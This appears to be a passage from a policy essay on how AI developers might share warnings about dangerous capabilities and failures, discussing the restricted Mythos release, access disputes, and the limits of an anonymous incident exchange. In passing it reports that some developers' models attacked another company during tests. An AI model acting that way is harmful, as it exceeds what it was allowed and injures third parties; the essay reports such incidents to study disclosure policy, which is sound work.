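Recipients of a warning about a dangerous capability can only prepare for it. When Anthropic introduced its first Mythos model in April 2026, it said the model's hacking skills made it too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, coordinated with US security agencies, the company gave access first to 12 American technology and financial companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, and later to about 40 more.

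This went further than an ISAC alert, because the companies received the capability itself as well as a warning about it. The case also suggests that developers will sometimes announce a dangerous capability voluntarily. Customers value a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, so the announcement was also advertising. A developer would not get that benefit from announcing that its model could help someone make a biological weapon.

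Deciding who should have access proved difficult. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The dispute still damaged officials' trust in Anthropic and came shortly before the order against Fable.

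An exchange that circulated reports without giving access to models would face a milder version of this problem. Adding members could help more people prepare, but any member could leak that a certain company had a model worth stealing. Competitors would learn what was possible and might hurry to match it. Such discoveries are also rare, so a developer that shared one might wait a long time for anything comparable in return. A small office with a duty to warn the right defenders, as in the 2024 disclosure plan, seems better suited to this information than an exchange whose members trade reports.

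### What changes when there are only a few developers

The best argument for an AI center is that few companies would have to take part. Gekker and colleagues point out that a few developers have much of the knowledge needed to secure advanced AI, and that when one discovers a failure, the others often don't learn of it until it happens again. The incidents of 2026 fit this description well. The developers face many of the same attackers, and some may use the same suppliers. Their security chiefs could all join one phone call, and a single warning could protect hundreds of millions of users. Outside testers such as AISI also make failures harder to hide, which gives a developer more reason to report its own first.

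Having so few members also makes it harder to report anonymously. A bank can report a break-in anonymously because dozens of others might have sent the report. With six developers, the model's behavior or the type of test would often identify the company. Anonymity therefore does little to protect an AI developer from embarrassment or lawsuits, and its report could become evidence against it. The Record noted in August that the recent disclosures had raised questions about liability and what companies should have to disclose.

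Developers published these failures anyway, in more detail than most companies give about a break-in. This is evidence that they will sometimes incriminate themselves, but the circumstances favored disclosure. The worst incidents happened in tests and caused limited damage. OpenAI's models had attacked another company, which could have gone public itself, and Anthropic disclosed its incidents just after a competitor had done the same. These disclosures don't show that a developer would promptly tell its rivals about a fault that had injured its own customers.

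A fault of that kind can also arise outside tests of hacking skills, since people increasingly leave models to carry out long tasks without supervision (AISI, 2026). The hospital's AI system that missed a drug allergy is a simpler example. Its developer could invent patient records that trigger the same mistake and send them through an exchange to other developers, who could test their own models on them that afternoon. No patient's data would leave the hospital, and the developer would not have to explain how it had trained the model. The exchange would not reach the doctor who had prescribed the drug, so the developer would still have to make sure that someone told her.
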